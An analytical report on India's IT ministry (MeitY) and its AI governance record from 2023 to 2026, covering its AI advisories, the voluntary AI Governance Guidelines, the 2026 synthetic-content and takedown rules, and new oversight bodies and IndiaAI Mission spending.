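# India's IT ministry (MeitY) and AI governance: an assessment of its record and influence

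## What is MeitY, and how has its position on regulating AI changed?

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, or MeitY, makes the Indian central government's policy on the internet and computing, and leads its work on artificial intelligence. Ashwini Vaishnaw was its minister in April 2023, when this history begins, and still held the post in December 2026. MeitY does not decide AI policy alone. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence. Their study for the think tank Carnegie India, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drew on seventeen anonymous interviews. They also found that some officials thought MeitY was too soft on AI's risks.

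Without going to Parliament, MeitY can issue advisories telling companies what it expects, publish guidelines, fund approved programmes such as the IndiaAI Mission, and amend the IT Rules. Amending the Rules has the most force because it can change what a large platform must do. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) protects an intermediary, meaning a service that stores or transmits other people's content, from liability for what its users post. This "safe harbour" is conditional, and the IT Rules of 2021 set many of the conditions. The government makes these rules under section 87 of the Act, as the lawyer Arya Tripathy (2024) explains in *Analysis*. Rule 3 lists the kinds of content, including misinformation and impersonation, that an intermediary must tell its users not to post. An intermediary that neglects this "due diligence" can lose its safe harbour and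 face prosecution for its users' content.

But rules cannot go beyond the Act they are made under. Licensing AI models, or imposing duties on companies that build models but don't host other people's content, would probably require Parliament to amend the IT Act or pass a new one. MeitY can only draft such legislation. The IT Act's categories already fit AI poorly. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that they were "being stretched too thin", since a system that generates text is not clearly an intermediary or a publisher.

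Two digital rights organisations have followed MeitY's use of these powers closely. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian group, campaigns and goes to court over online speech, privacy and surveillance. SFLC.in is a legal organisation whose work includes collecting the government's answers to Parliament, as in *A Compilation of Parliamentary Questions during Monsoon Session 2023*.

### No law, then a permission requirement

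On 5 April 2023 Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha (the lower house of Parliament), asked whether the government planned to regulate AI. Vaishnaw replied in writing that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth" of AI, Deccan Herald reported. According to LatestLY, he also acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and pointed to government work on standards for responsible AI. His reason for not regulating was economic, as he expected AI to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported. A few days earlier Sridhar Vembu, the head of the Indian software company Zoho, had called for immediate steps to regulate AI.

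"No regulation" was probably never the settled view of the whole ministry. Around the time of Vaishnaw's reply, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a proposed new law for the internet. The blueprint included the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". About two months after the reply, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister, indicated that India would regulate AI through that Act. Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), a commentary distributed by the news agency PTI, called this a U-turn. The Act had still not been passed by November 2024, when Mohanty and Sahu described it as a proposal and MeitY was considering an amendment to the IT Act as the quicker route.

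Meanwhile the ministry turned to advisories, issuing one on 26 December 2023 that reminded intermediaries of their duties under the IT Rules, mainly out of concern about deepfakes. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house, that failure to observe those duties would count as non-compliance with the Rules. This was a fairly ordinary use of an advisory, since the duties already existed.

MeitY took a different approach in its advisory of 1 March 2024, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It told all intermediaries and platforms that they could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". They had to comply immediately and report back within 15 days. The only reason MeitY gave was that intermediaries were failing in their due diligence.

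The law firm JSA, in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), connected the advisory to a more immediate cause, a row over Google's Gemini. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, Google's AI was asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and answered that he was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". A general election was also weeks away, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the advisory as part of a wider government push against AI misinformation before the vote.

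It is hard to see how anyone could have complied with the permission clause. Tripathy points out that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory for establishing that a model had been adequately tested, and that MeitY had not said what an application should contain or how it would be decided. Every large language model makes mistakes, so the word "unreliable", read literally, covered every such model.

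The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Startups warned that the requirement could put them out of business and favour larger firms with compliance departments. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the legal site IPRMENTLAW. Amber Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation objected that it cited no legal authority.

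The ministers then tried to narrow the advisory by explaining it. Chandrasekhar posted on X that it was meant for "significant and large platforms", not startups. On 4 March Vaishnaw said it applied to significant social media intermediaries, a category that starts at five million registered users in India, and that it was not binding. The text contained neither limit. MeitY had addressed it to everyone and included a warning of prosecution.

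### What MeitY dropped and what it kept

On 15 March, one day before the first status reports were due, MeitY replaced the 1 March advisory. The table compares the original text with the revised version, as described by the law firms AZB & Partners in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) and JSA in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024).

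| Clause | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Necessary before offering an under-tested or unreliable model | Gone |
| Status report to MeitY | Due within 15 days | Gone |
| Label warning that output may be wrong | Necessary, on top of permission | Stays, and is now enough for release |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested as a way to warn users | Stays, or an equivalent mechanism |
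| Bias, discrimination and elections | Platforms must not permit bias or discrimination, or threats to the electoral process | Unchanged |
| Unlawful content | Covers Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Wider: adds all other laws in force |
| Telling users the consequences of unlawful content | Necessary, including through terms of service | Unchanged |
| Label or metadata on possible deepfakes | Must help trace the tool, its user or the first originator | Wider: must also help trace whoever alters the content later |
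| Who must comply | All intermediaries and platforms | All intermediaries and platforms |

The revised advisory dropped the permission clause and the status report but little else, although news reports called it a withdrawal. It also expanded two of the remaining duties. JSA counts the coverage of all platforms as another extension, but the March 1 text already covered them. As AZB & Partners points out, the new version left out the ministers' promises to spare startups. A small company had only a social media post and some press remarks to suggest that it was exempt.

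AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding, because MeitY had not issued it under any applicable provision of the IT Act. Tripathy partly agrees, but points out that some clauses, including those on unlawful content and on informing users, restate Rule 3. A platform that ignores those clauses is breaking the Rules whether or not the advisory itself is binding.

AZB & Partners found nothing in Rule 3(1)(b) or elsewhere in the IT Rules that specifically makes biased or discriminatory output unlawful, and MeitY defined neither term. Gupta's objection therefore applies to the bias clause as well as the permission clause. Taken literally, the objection is too broad, because the advisory did name the IT Act and the IT Rules in its subject line and cited Rule 3(1)(b) for unlawful content. But it lacked any provision that allowed MeitY to forbid bias in a model's answers or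 make companies ask permission. MeitY dropped the permission requirement and kept the bias clause, and the revised advisory was still in force in November 2024.

An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that the March 1 advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. That would fit the ministry's usual preference for what it calls a light touch. But the claim rests on a single anonymous remark, and one would expect an official to say this about an embarrassing document. MeitY signed the advisory, and its ministers defended it.

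### From "not at this stage" to "the time has come"

After March 2024 the ministry went back to relying on existing law, though it avoided saying so outright. In December 2024 Rajeev Shukla, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government was planning an AI law and, if not, why not. Vaishnaw's answer, in the Rajya Sabha's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), does not say whether it was. He listed hallucination, bias, misinformation and deepfakes as challenges, pointed to the IT Rules and the 2023 data protection law, and mentioned that an advisory group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser was working on an India-specific regulatory framework.

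On 5 November 2025, MeitY released the non-binding India AI Governance Guidelines and chose not to propose an AI law. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), the government told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December that existing laws and industry regulators could handle many of the risks, and that a single law across all sectors was not necessary at that stage.

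Mohanty and Sahu had found broad support for this position a year earlier. Officials, companies and civil society largely agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. Nobody they interviewed from industry wanted a standalone law, and most interviewees from civil society opposed a comprehensive one. Several in civil society did want binding rules for particular high-risk uses, and one activist wanted immediate limits on the government's use of AI.

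MeitY's position changed again in 2026. In February it amended the IT Rules to cover synthetic content, which it could do alone. In June Vaishnaw told PTI that the IT law long predated the rapid rise of AI and that a new legal framework might be necessary. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the IT secretary and the ministry's most senior civil servant, went further. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) quotes him as saying that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He thought existing law had been adequate for the first concerns, such as deepfakes, and he presented the change as an option that he and the minister had always left open, to be considered when the time was right. He declined to give a date because officials could draft a bill but could not say when it would come out.

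On 8 October 2026, at the launch of a World Bank report, IT minister Vaishnaw said that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports that the paper would be the basis for regulations covering safety, security and skills. Vaishnaw also said that a law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed a "techno-legal approach" combining rules with technical tools, and that industry would have to do most of the regulating.

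IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he named safety as the most important point and called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society. It also quotes him as saying "I will request the department to come out with" the paper. If he meant that literally, he announced a deadline for the paper before asking his officials to write it.

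At a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, his firmest statement so far. But he said the consultation paper would come in the "coming weeks", a vaguer commitment than the earlier 30-day deadline, which expired on 7 November. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi reported the same promise the day after the conference. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments. As of that date, there was no sign that MeitY had published it.

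### Nimble, or a flip-flop?

Karthik Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a May 2024 brief for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, gives the most favourable account of the March 2024 episode. He argues that issuing the advisory and then withdrawing it shows the "nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach, which is to seek AI's economic benefits, act when problems arise, and correct measures that do not work. The argument has some merit, since two weeks is a short time for a government to drop a bad rule, and a statute with the same permission clause would have been much harder to undo.

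Nachiappan's own account of the advisory makes the praise harder to accept. He says that it did not make its targets clear, explain the consequences of ignoring it, or define "under-tested and unreliable", and that the government's clarifications "muddied the waters further". MeitY could have found all of these faults by showing a draft to a few companies and lawyers first. Nachiappan also argues that regulatory confusion did not put investors off, but his example, Nvidia's partnerships with Reliance and Tata, dates from September 2023, six months before the advisory.

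The Wire used the headline "Policy Flip-Flop" to criticize the March 1 advisory as a departure from the earlier promise not to regulate, not to describe the advisory's withdrawal two weeks later. Mohanty and Sahu make a similar point more mildly, writing that the government has "oscillated" since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly because different parts of it want different things.

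Both labels are too broad. A ministry is doing its job when it changes its position because the world has changed, but not when it does so because it published something unworkable, even if the new position is better. A fair test of each change is to ask what MeitY could have known by then that it did not know when it took the earlier position.

By that test, the replacement of 15 March 2024 was a reversal forced by backlash. Nothing about AI models, deepfakes or the coming election had changed in a fortnight. AZB & Partners presume industry concerns were the cause, Mohanty and Sahu say the withdrawal followed sharp criticism, and there is no rival explanation. The surviving clauses also suggest that backlash was the cause, since MeitY removed what companies had protested about most loudly but kept the bias duty, which had much the same legal weakness.

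The 1 March advisory responded to a new event, Gemini's answer about Modi. But one embarrassing answer from one company's product is a weak justification for requiring permission for every AI model in the country, and the ministry did not cite it as the reason.

The ministry appears to have been divided when its position shifted in mid-2023. The minister had told Parliament that no law was under consideration while the ministry had a blueprint for one, and his deputy went on to promote it. The shift was not a response to backlash or new facts. The 2025 decision against a law was hardly a change, since it was close to the April 2023 position but with better reasons. The words "at that stage" left room for a later law.

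The ministry's 2026 shift toward an AI law is the change most likely to have been a response to new facts. No public outcry forced it, and industry had shown little interest in a standalone law. AI systems had also become far more capable since the ministry set out its position in 2023. But the ministry has barely made this argument. Vaishnaw's point in June, that the IT Act predates modern AI, was just as true in April 2023, when he saw no need for a law. Deepfakes, his main example in October, had worried MeitY since at least December 2023, and Krishnan said in July that existing law had coped with them so far. EconoTimes noted that the minister did not say what had prompted the change. The shift was probably justified, but readers have to guess which facts had changed since the December 2025 statement.

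The ministry's explanation for the late paper is the first in which it has pointed to advanced models as such. The explanation is reasonable, since a consultation paper built around deepfakes could quickly look out of date in late 2026, but it accounts for only part of the delay. Events after 7 November cannot explain why the paper missed that date, and Vaishnaw had already stopped promising it by 23 October. Advanced models will also keep developing, so if that is a reason to hold back a list of questions for the public now, it will still be one next month. MeitY could publish the paper and mark which parts are uncertain, since consultations are largely meant to address such uncertainty.

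## Do MeitY's guidelines and rules protect the public?

In November 2025 MeitY issued voluntary AI guidelines for companies. Three months later it amended the IT Rules, which are binding, and a platform that breaks them risks losing its safe harbour. The two measures cover different people and different harms, and the binding one has so far had a much larger effect.

### What the Guidelines ask for

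A committee that MeitY appointed in July 2025 wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Eight of its eleven listed members had roles in ministries, the IndiaAI programme or NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The others came from the engineering institute IIT Madras, the law firm Trilegal and iSPIRT, a software industry group. One member, Amlan Mohanty, had co-written the Carnegie India study that found little support for a comprehensive AI law. No member came from a digital rights organisation, though an earlier draft had received more than 2,500 public submissions.

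The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Most are hard to object to. The exception is innovation over restraint, which ranks one good above another: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

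The committee relied on existing law for most harms. It reasoned that criminal law and the IT Act already cover deepfake impersonation, and that the 2023 data protection law covers training on personal data without consent. But it wanted an urgent review for gaps, and gave the example of AI that reads medical scans, which someone could use to find out the sex of a foetus and get around the ban on sex selection.

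Everything else is voluntary. The Guidelines recommend that companies publish transparency reports, certify themselves, write internal policies and let competitors and civil society monitor them. They list loss of control over AI systems among six categories of risk, and recommend human checks at critical decision points, or automatic circuit breakers where a human would be too slow. But they don't require companies to test a model before releasing it or to report accidents afterwards.

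The committee accepted that binding enforcement might be needed later, and wrote that MeitY "may publish a schedule" to ensure compliance within 9 to 12 months. The twelve months ended on 5 November 2026, and MeitY does not appear to have published a schedule. A month earlier, Vaishnaw was still promising a public consultation paper on regulation, so general duties for AI developers were not imminent. Labels on synthetic content became mandatory during those twelve months, but MeitY had proposed them before it released the Guidelines.

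### The case against the Guidelines

The Internet Freedom Foundation set out its objections in an article that the news site The Wire republished as *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* (2025). It wanted the framework to rest on Articles 14, 19 and 21 of the Constitution, which it invokes for equality, free expression and privacy, but the committee wrote about ethics and fairness instead. This matters because someone an algorithm treats unfairly has a legal claim for breach of a fundamental right, but not for a lapse in "responsible innovation".

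The foundation is most worried about the state's own use of AI. It points out that biometric mismatches can already cut people off from food rations, yet the Guidelines place no special duties on government bodies. There is no public register of the algorithms used in welfare or policing, no right to deal with a human for essential services, and no ombudsman for algorithmic harm. The foundation also objects that the new oversight bodies would be under MeitY's influence, with no independent legal mandate and no clear power to halt a harmful deployment.

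Some of this criticism is overstated. The committee proposed that the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, not MeitY, chair the main coordinating group. But every seat it suggested there went to a ministry, a regulator or an official advisory body, so the complaint about independence stands. The foundation also reads "innovation over restraint" as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain. Taken literally, the principle favours innovation only when other things are equal. In practice it may have much the same effect as the presumption the foundation describes, because the committee itself noted that India lacks systematic data on AI harms, and a regulator without data will seldom be able to show that other things are not equal.

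The foundation welcomed the plan for new institutions as a step towards state capacity, and the repeated acknowledgement that AI can cause harm. It also preferred the final language on certifying content to the earlier draft, which it says called for fingerprinting AI content with identity markers.

Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, was harsher. He found the Guidelines "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability, and concluded that they "do not achieve much" apart from giving India a framework to show at its February 2026 AI summit. That is about right for people harmed by an AI system, since the Guidelines gave them no new remedy. It is less fair to the Guidelines as a whole, because the committee also identified a serious gap in the IT Act that Sinha does not discuss.

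### The ministry's defence

In remarks quoted by Sinha, Krishnan, the IT secretary, called this a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The committee reasoned that voluntary measures can adapt quickly and will produce evidence for binding rules later. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary, and to prioritise real and present harm or threats to life and livelihood. MeitY's own experience supports the caution about approvals, because in March 2024 it demanded that companies seek permission for untested models, though it had no means of testing them.

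Existing law protects people only if someone enforces it, and enforcement is the weak point. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", that it is unclear how liability falls on developers, deployers and users, and that users often have no effective way to complain. The foundation would agree with all three points. The two sides disagree about whether these problems can wait, and the case for waiting was stronger in November 2025, when the 9 to 12 months still lay ahead.

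### The binding rules on synthetic content

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules in October 2025, SCC Online (2026) dates the final notification to 10 February 2026, and the rules took effect ten days later. SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021* called the aim "commendable" and the draft "impractical and overbroad". The ministry then fixed several of the faults that SFLC.in had listed, as a comparison with the account by Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, makes clear. (Singh's article, from August, treats the rules as a proposal, but they had been in force since February.)

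| Point | October 2025 draft | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as synthetic | Broad enough, in SFLC.in's reading, to cover upscaling a photo or summarising a text | Audio and visual material made or altered to look real; excludes routine good-faith edits, accessibility improvements and some educational uses |
| Label | At least 10% of the image, or the first 10% of an audio clip | "Prominent", with no fixed size |
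| Permanent metadata | Necessary | Necessary where possible |
| Removal after a government or court order | 36 hours, as in the Rules at the time | Three hours |
| Complaints about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours, as in the Rules at the time | Two hours |

The final rules are milder than the draft on labels but much stricter on removal. MeitY drafted them in some haste. Six days after they came into force, it issued its *Corrigenda* (2026) because the notification had cited the code of criminal procedure and left out the penal code.

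The Internet Freedom Foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group, criticised the final text that month in *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. According to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026), they accepted that the definition was narrower but found no explicit exemption for journalism, art or satire. They also warned that, without a judge's order, a platform may have to tell the authorities the identity of a user who breaks the rules.

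They also worry that permanent metadata could expose a whistleblower who redacts a document with an AI tool. That example is doubtful, since a redacted document is not an image made to look real, and the exemption for good-faith edits would probably cover it. A better example is a source who appears on video with an AI-altered face or voice. The clip could well count as synthetic, and the source would have good reason to fear an identifier that nobody is allowed to remove.

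### Can the rules reach a chatbot?

SFLC.in's most basic objection is that the rules may not apply to the companies that make generative AI. The IT Act defines an intermediary as someone who, on behalf of another person, "receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record or provides a service relating to it. It defines an originator as someone other than an intermediary who sends, generates, stores or transmits a message, or causes that to happen. Only the definition of an originator includes the word "generates". ChatGPT and Claude write answers to prompts rather than merely passing on somebody else's text, so SFLC.in concludes that such services are not intermediaries.

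Safe harbour also fits chatbots poorly. Section 79 usually requires that an intermediary not select or modify what it transmits, but a chatbot composes the whole answer. If a chatbot company is not an intermediary, the IT Rules do not bind it, and MeitY cannot extend the Act's scope by rewriting them. SFLC.in therefore argues that only Parliament can close the gap, by amending the Act.

A chatbot might still count as an intermediary. The phrase "provides any service" is very wide, and the definition of intermediary already includes search engines and cyber cafes. Arguably, the user who types a prompt also "causes" the message to be generated and is therefore its originator, which would leave the chatbot as the service in between. A court might accept that argument, but it would still have trouble finding that the service modifies nothing.

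MeitY's committee reached nearly the same view as SFLC.in. It wrote in the Guidelines that section 79 immunity would apparently not apply to many AI systems that generate or modify content, and that the government should amend the IT Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and who is liable. Three months later the ministry amended the Rules instead of the Act. Under the final text, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench, "information" used for unlawful acts includes synthetic content. This does not settle whether a company that generates such content is an intermediary.

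The main penalty under the Rules is the loss of safe harbour, which is a serious threat to platforms such as Instagram or YouTube. It has no effect on a chatbot company that never had safe harbour, although the company could still be liable under ordinary law for what its product writes. The labelling duty is therefore harder to enforce against companies whose tools make deepfakes than against platforms that display them.

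### Three hours and a machine

Singh reports that officials defend the shorter deadline by arguing that 36 hours was too slow once something had gone viral. This argument is very strong for fake nude images, since most of the damage may be done in the first evening, and the two-hour limit on such complaints is probably the best part of the amendments. But the three-hour limit applies to any content that an authority deems unlawful, not just deepfakes, and since 2023 state agencies, including the police, have been able to send notices about content barred under any law.

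The Internet Freedom Foundation and its co-authors predicted that platforms given only three hours to act would monitor posts in advance and automatically block legitimate journalism. SFLC.in had praised an Election Commission advisory with the same time limit, but that limit applied to parties and candidates removing their own misleading campaign material. Platforms have a harder task than a party reviewing material it made itself, because they must judge strangers' posts at any hour and in any of India's languages.

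MeitY also made automated tools compulsory for large platforms, which formerly had to "endeavour" to use them. One government notice can now lead to the removal of thousands of posts, because the amended Rule 4(4), as described in Sinha (2026), *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, requires these platforms to find and block anything "exactly identical" to material already removed after a notice.

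Meta was heavily affected, restricting 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026). Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more legal requests. Only Indonesia had more restrictions, at 20.6 million, and Meta says over 20 million of those concerned gambling. Requests do seem to be rising, at least at other companies. Google received formal requests covering more than 65,000 items in India in the same half-year, its highest figure ever. Sinha reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, or nearly 2,000 a day, through Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices. State authorities sent 82% of them.

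None of these figures shows how many of the items were deepfakes, or how many were unlawful. Many identical copies could mean that the system is efficiently removing scams. The known individual cases are less reassuring. Sinha writes that Instagram's automated systems restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account for weeks and took down reels by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court proceedings. In November SFLC.in drew attention to withheld posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, the former president of the opposition Congress party. Congress's youth wing lists birthday greetings and a wedding invitation that were blocked, and says their only common feature is the name or photograph of her son Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition.

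Those posts were not "exactly identical" to one another. Meta may be matching a photograph that also appeared in a post the government had ordered removed. That would explain some of the cases, but not those that share only a name. Meta may be partly at fault, and the ministry has taken that position. The rules call for "appropriate human oversight" of the automated tools, and Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports that in August the government asked Meta to have people review AI-led takedowns. *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026) reports that in October a senior official told Hindustan Times that MeitY was not issuing takedown orders.

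Most takedown notices come from the states, but MeitY wrote the rule that extends them to copies of the same content, and that rule encourages platforms to block too much. A platform that misses a copy can lose its safe harbour. Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that platforms keep this protection when they remove content in line with the rules. There is no comparable penalty for excessive blocking, so any sensible compliance department will filter broadly. Critics predicted this in February, and the ministry could have done so too.

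Users whose posts are taken down are told little about why. The notices in the youth wing's petition mention an automated system and "legal requirements" but cite no order, so a user cannot tell which agency objected or what it objected to. Surya (2026) reports in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* that an information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to similar questions sent to the Delhi police.

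The courts have not yet ruled on Rule 4(4). The Delhi High Court issued notice on LiveLaw's challenge on 19 November, LiveLaw (2026) reported, and the youth wing filed its own petition six days later. Meta replied on 3 December that the petitioner should first have gone to its grievance officer, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027. Sinha suggests that the rule is vulnerable because notices under the IT Rules bypass the safeguards in section 69A of the IT Act, the government's main blocking power. The Supreme Court upheld section 69A in 2015 because it had narrow grounds and safeguards such as written reasons and a chance for the speaker to be heard. Automated copies of the notices, he argues, bypass those safeguards even further.

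### Strict on speech, light on developers and the state?

Together, the criticisms describe a ministry that advises AI developers and government users but imposes deadlines on online speech. Sinha had noticed this pattern by November 2025, when he wrote that only the "politically sensitive issue of deepfakes" had been singled out for regulation, while facial recognition in public services was left alone.

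The pattern holds, with some qualifications. The data protection law covers developers who train on personal data, though the committee listed unsettled questions about how far the law exempts publicly available data. Financial firms answer to the Reserve Bank. MeitY did try once to impose a strict duty on AI models, through the permission clause of March 2024, but the attempt failed.

Much of MeitY's focus on platforms also has an innocent explanation. The ministry can amend the IT Rules without going to Parliament, and those rules govern intermediaries such as online platforms. If it wants to act quickly on deepfakes, it is likely to start there, whatever it thinks of free speech. Deepfakes were also the AI harm that Indian politicians and the public were complaining about.

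This explanation accounts for the labels and the two-hour rule for intimate images, but not for a three-hour deadline on every kind of unlawful content, which has no particular connection with AI. It also does not explain why MeitY has been silent on the state's own systems. MeitY could start to address this now, without new powers, by publishing a register of the algorithms in its own programmes and pressing the agencies that use Sahyog to disclose how many of their notices concern deepfakes.

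## Have MeitY's AI institutions and programmes delivered?

Relying on voluntary guidelines makes institutions more important, because somebody still has to test models, notice when existing law fails and decide which agency should act. MeitY has created several bodies to do this. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to build up the country's own AI. The Mission has produced cheap computing and several Indian models, but has spent far less than budgeted. The oversight bodies have so far produced almost nothing that the public can see.

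### AIGEG and its expert committee

On 13 April 2026 MeitY set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) to coordinate AI policy across the government. Vaishnaw chairs it, and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is vice-chair. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the other members include the Principal Scientific Adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, three departmental secretaries and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

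The Guidelines called for the Principal Scientific Adviser to be chair and for regulators to have seats. MeitY instead made its own minister chair and left the regulators out. The Internet Freedom Foundation's complaint that MeitY would have too much influence over the new institutions now looks fair, though it looked overstated in November 2025.

AIGEG's mandate is broad. In its memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), MeitY asked the group to coordinate ministries and sector regulators, and to issue guidelines that make firms accountable for compliance. The news site Tech Observer reports that the mandate also includes a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, which should cover the jobs and cities most at risk of disruption. The group must also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based partly on whether the law is ready and whether displaced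 workers could get help.

The missing regulators include the Reserve Bank, the telecom and securities regulators, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. Nadkarni reports that their absence has raised doubts about how comprehensive the arrangement is. This objection is strong because the Guidelines leave most AI harms to existing law, and these agencies enforce much of it. The Reserve Bank, for example, would probably learn of a bank's discriminatory lending model before any government secretary in Delhi.

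IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* comes closest to an official reply. It says that regulators keep their "domain-specific roles", which answers a fear that AIGEG would take over their work but doesn't explain how the group will coordinate agencies that have no seat on it. The secretaries for telecommunications and economic affairs could pass on some of what the regulators know, but they run government departments and cannot commit an independent regulator to anything. MeitY could fix most of this by inviting the regulators to meetings.

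A second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), was set up to advise AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and developments abroad. MeitY signed *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) on the same day as the AIGEG memorandum and announced the committee five days later. The ministry's secretary, Krishnan, chairs it. Two of its five other members are academics, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar. The other three represent industry associations: NASSCOM for software, MAIT for hardware, and the Data Security Council of India. TPEC has no member from a trade union or a digital rights group, although AIGEG has to plan for job losses.

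When TPEC was launched, Tech Observer noted that MeitY had not announced any meetings or priorities. Nearly eight months later, there appear to be no public reports of either body meeting, making a decision or publishing anything. They may have met privately, as government committees often do, but the "deploy, pilot, defer" list is useful only if hospitals and state governments can read it.

Officials had described more specific plans in April. They said AIGEG would push for one legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including foreign ones (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). They also expected it to concentrate funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months. It is too early to judge the funding plan, since even 12 months would run until April 2027. The legal framework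 has made little visible progress. The consultation paper that should precede any such framework is late, and Vaishnaw spoke of asking his department, not AIGEG, for it.

### The AI Safety Institute

India's AI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a central office coordinates research at universities and other partners. This is cheaper than building a laboratory and uses existing expertise. But a network of academics with their own projects may struggle to test an important new model in the weeks after its release.

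Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) gives the institute's purpose as safety testing, standards and evaluation. Its record is much harder to establish, because figures for its staff and its own budget are not readily available, and no published model test, testing tool or incident database is easy to find. Some of its partners may have published work under their own names, so this doesn't prove that it has done nothing. Still, by October 2026 it had made so little impression that an opinion piece, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), could call for India to get one.

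People in the industry want this capacity too. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X and opposes a blanket AI law, told Business Standard that India's immediate priority should be the ability to test AI systems independently, not another set of principles. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured wants an independent regulator that could demand tests and delay an unsafe release. He is a testing specialist and might gain from such a rule, but he makes a good point about what the tests should cover. India mostly uses models built elsewhere, and someone needs to check how they handle Indian languages, regional accents, caste and religion, which foreign institutes are unlikely to do thoroughly.

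The same gap helped make MeitY's March 2024 permission requirement unworkable. An incident database would be an inexpensive first step and would supply the data on AI harms that MeitY's committee found missing.

### Where is the IndiaAI Mission's money?

The IndiaAI Mission has far more money than these bodies, on paper. Reports of its spending often seem to contradict each other because they use figures from different stages of the Indian budget process. The table shows the main stages, with figures from *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) and *India AI Mission*, by the think tank Takshashila Institution.

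| Stage | Meaning | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Approved outlay | Ceiling for all five years | About ₹10,372 crore |
| Budget estimate | Plan at the start of a financial year, which runs from April to March | ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26; ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27 |
| Revised estimate | Updated plan, late in the same year | ₹173 crore for 2024–25; ₹800 crore for 2025–26 |
| Sanctioned | Promised to particular projects, often payable later | Probably the ₹1,100 crore of computing subsidies |
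| Released | Money made available to the programme | ₹21.79 crore in 2024–25; ₹379.15 crore in 2025–26 |
| Actual | Spending in the final accounts | ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25 |

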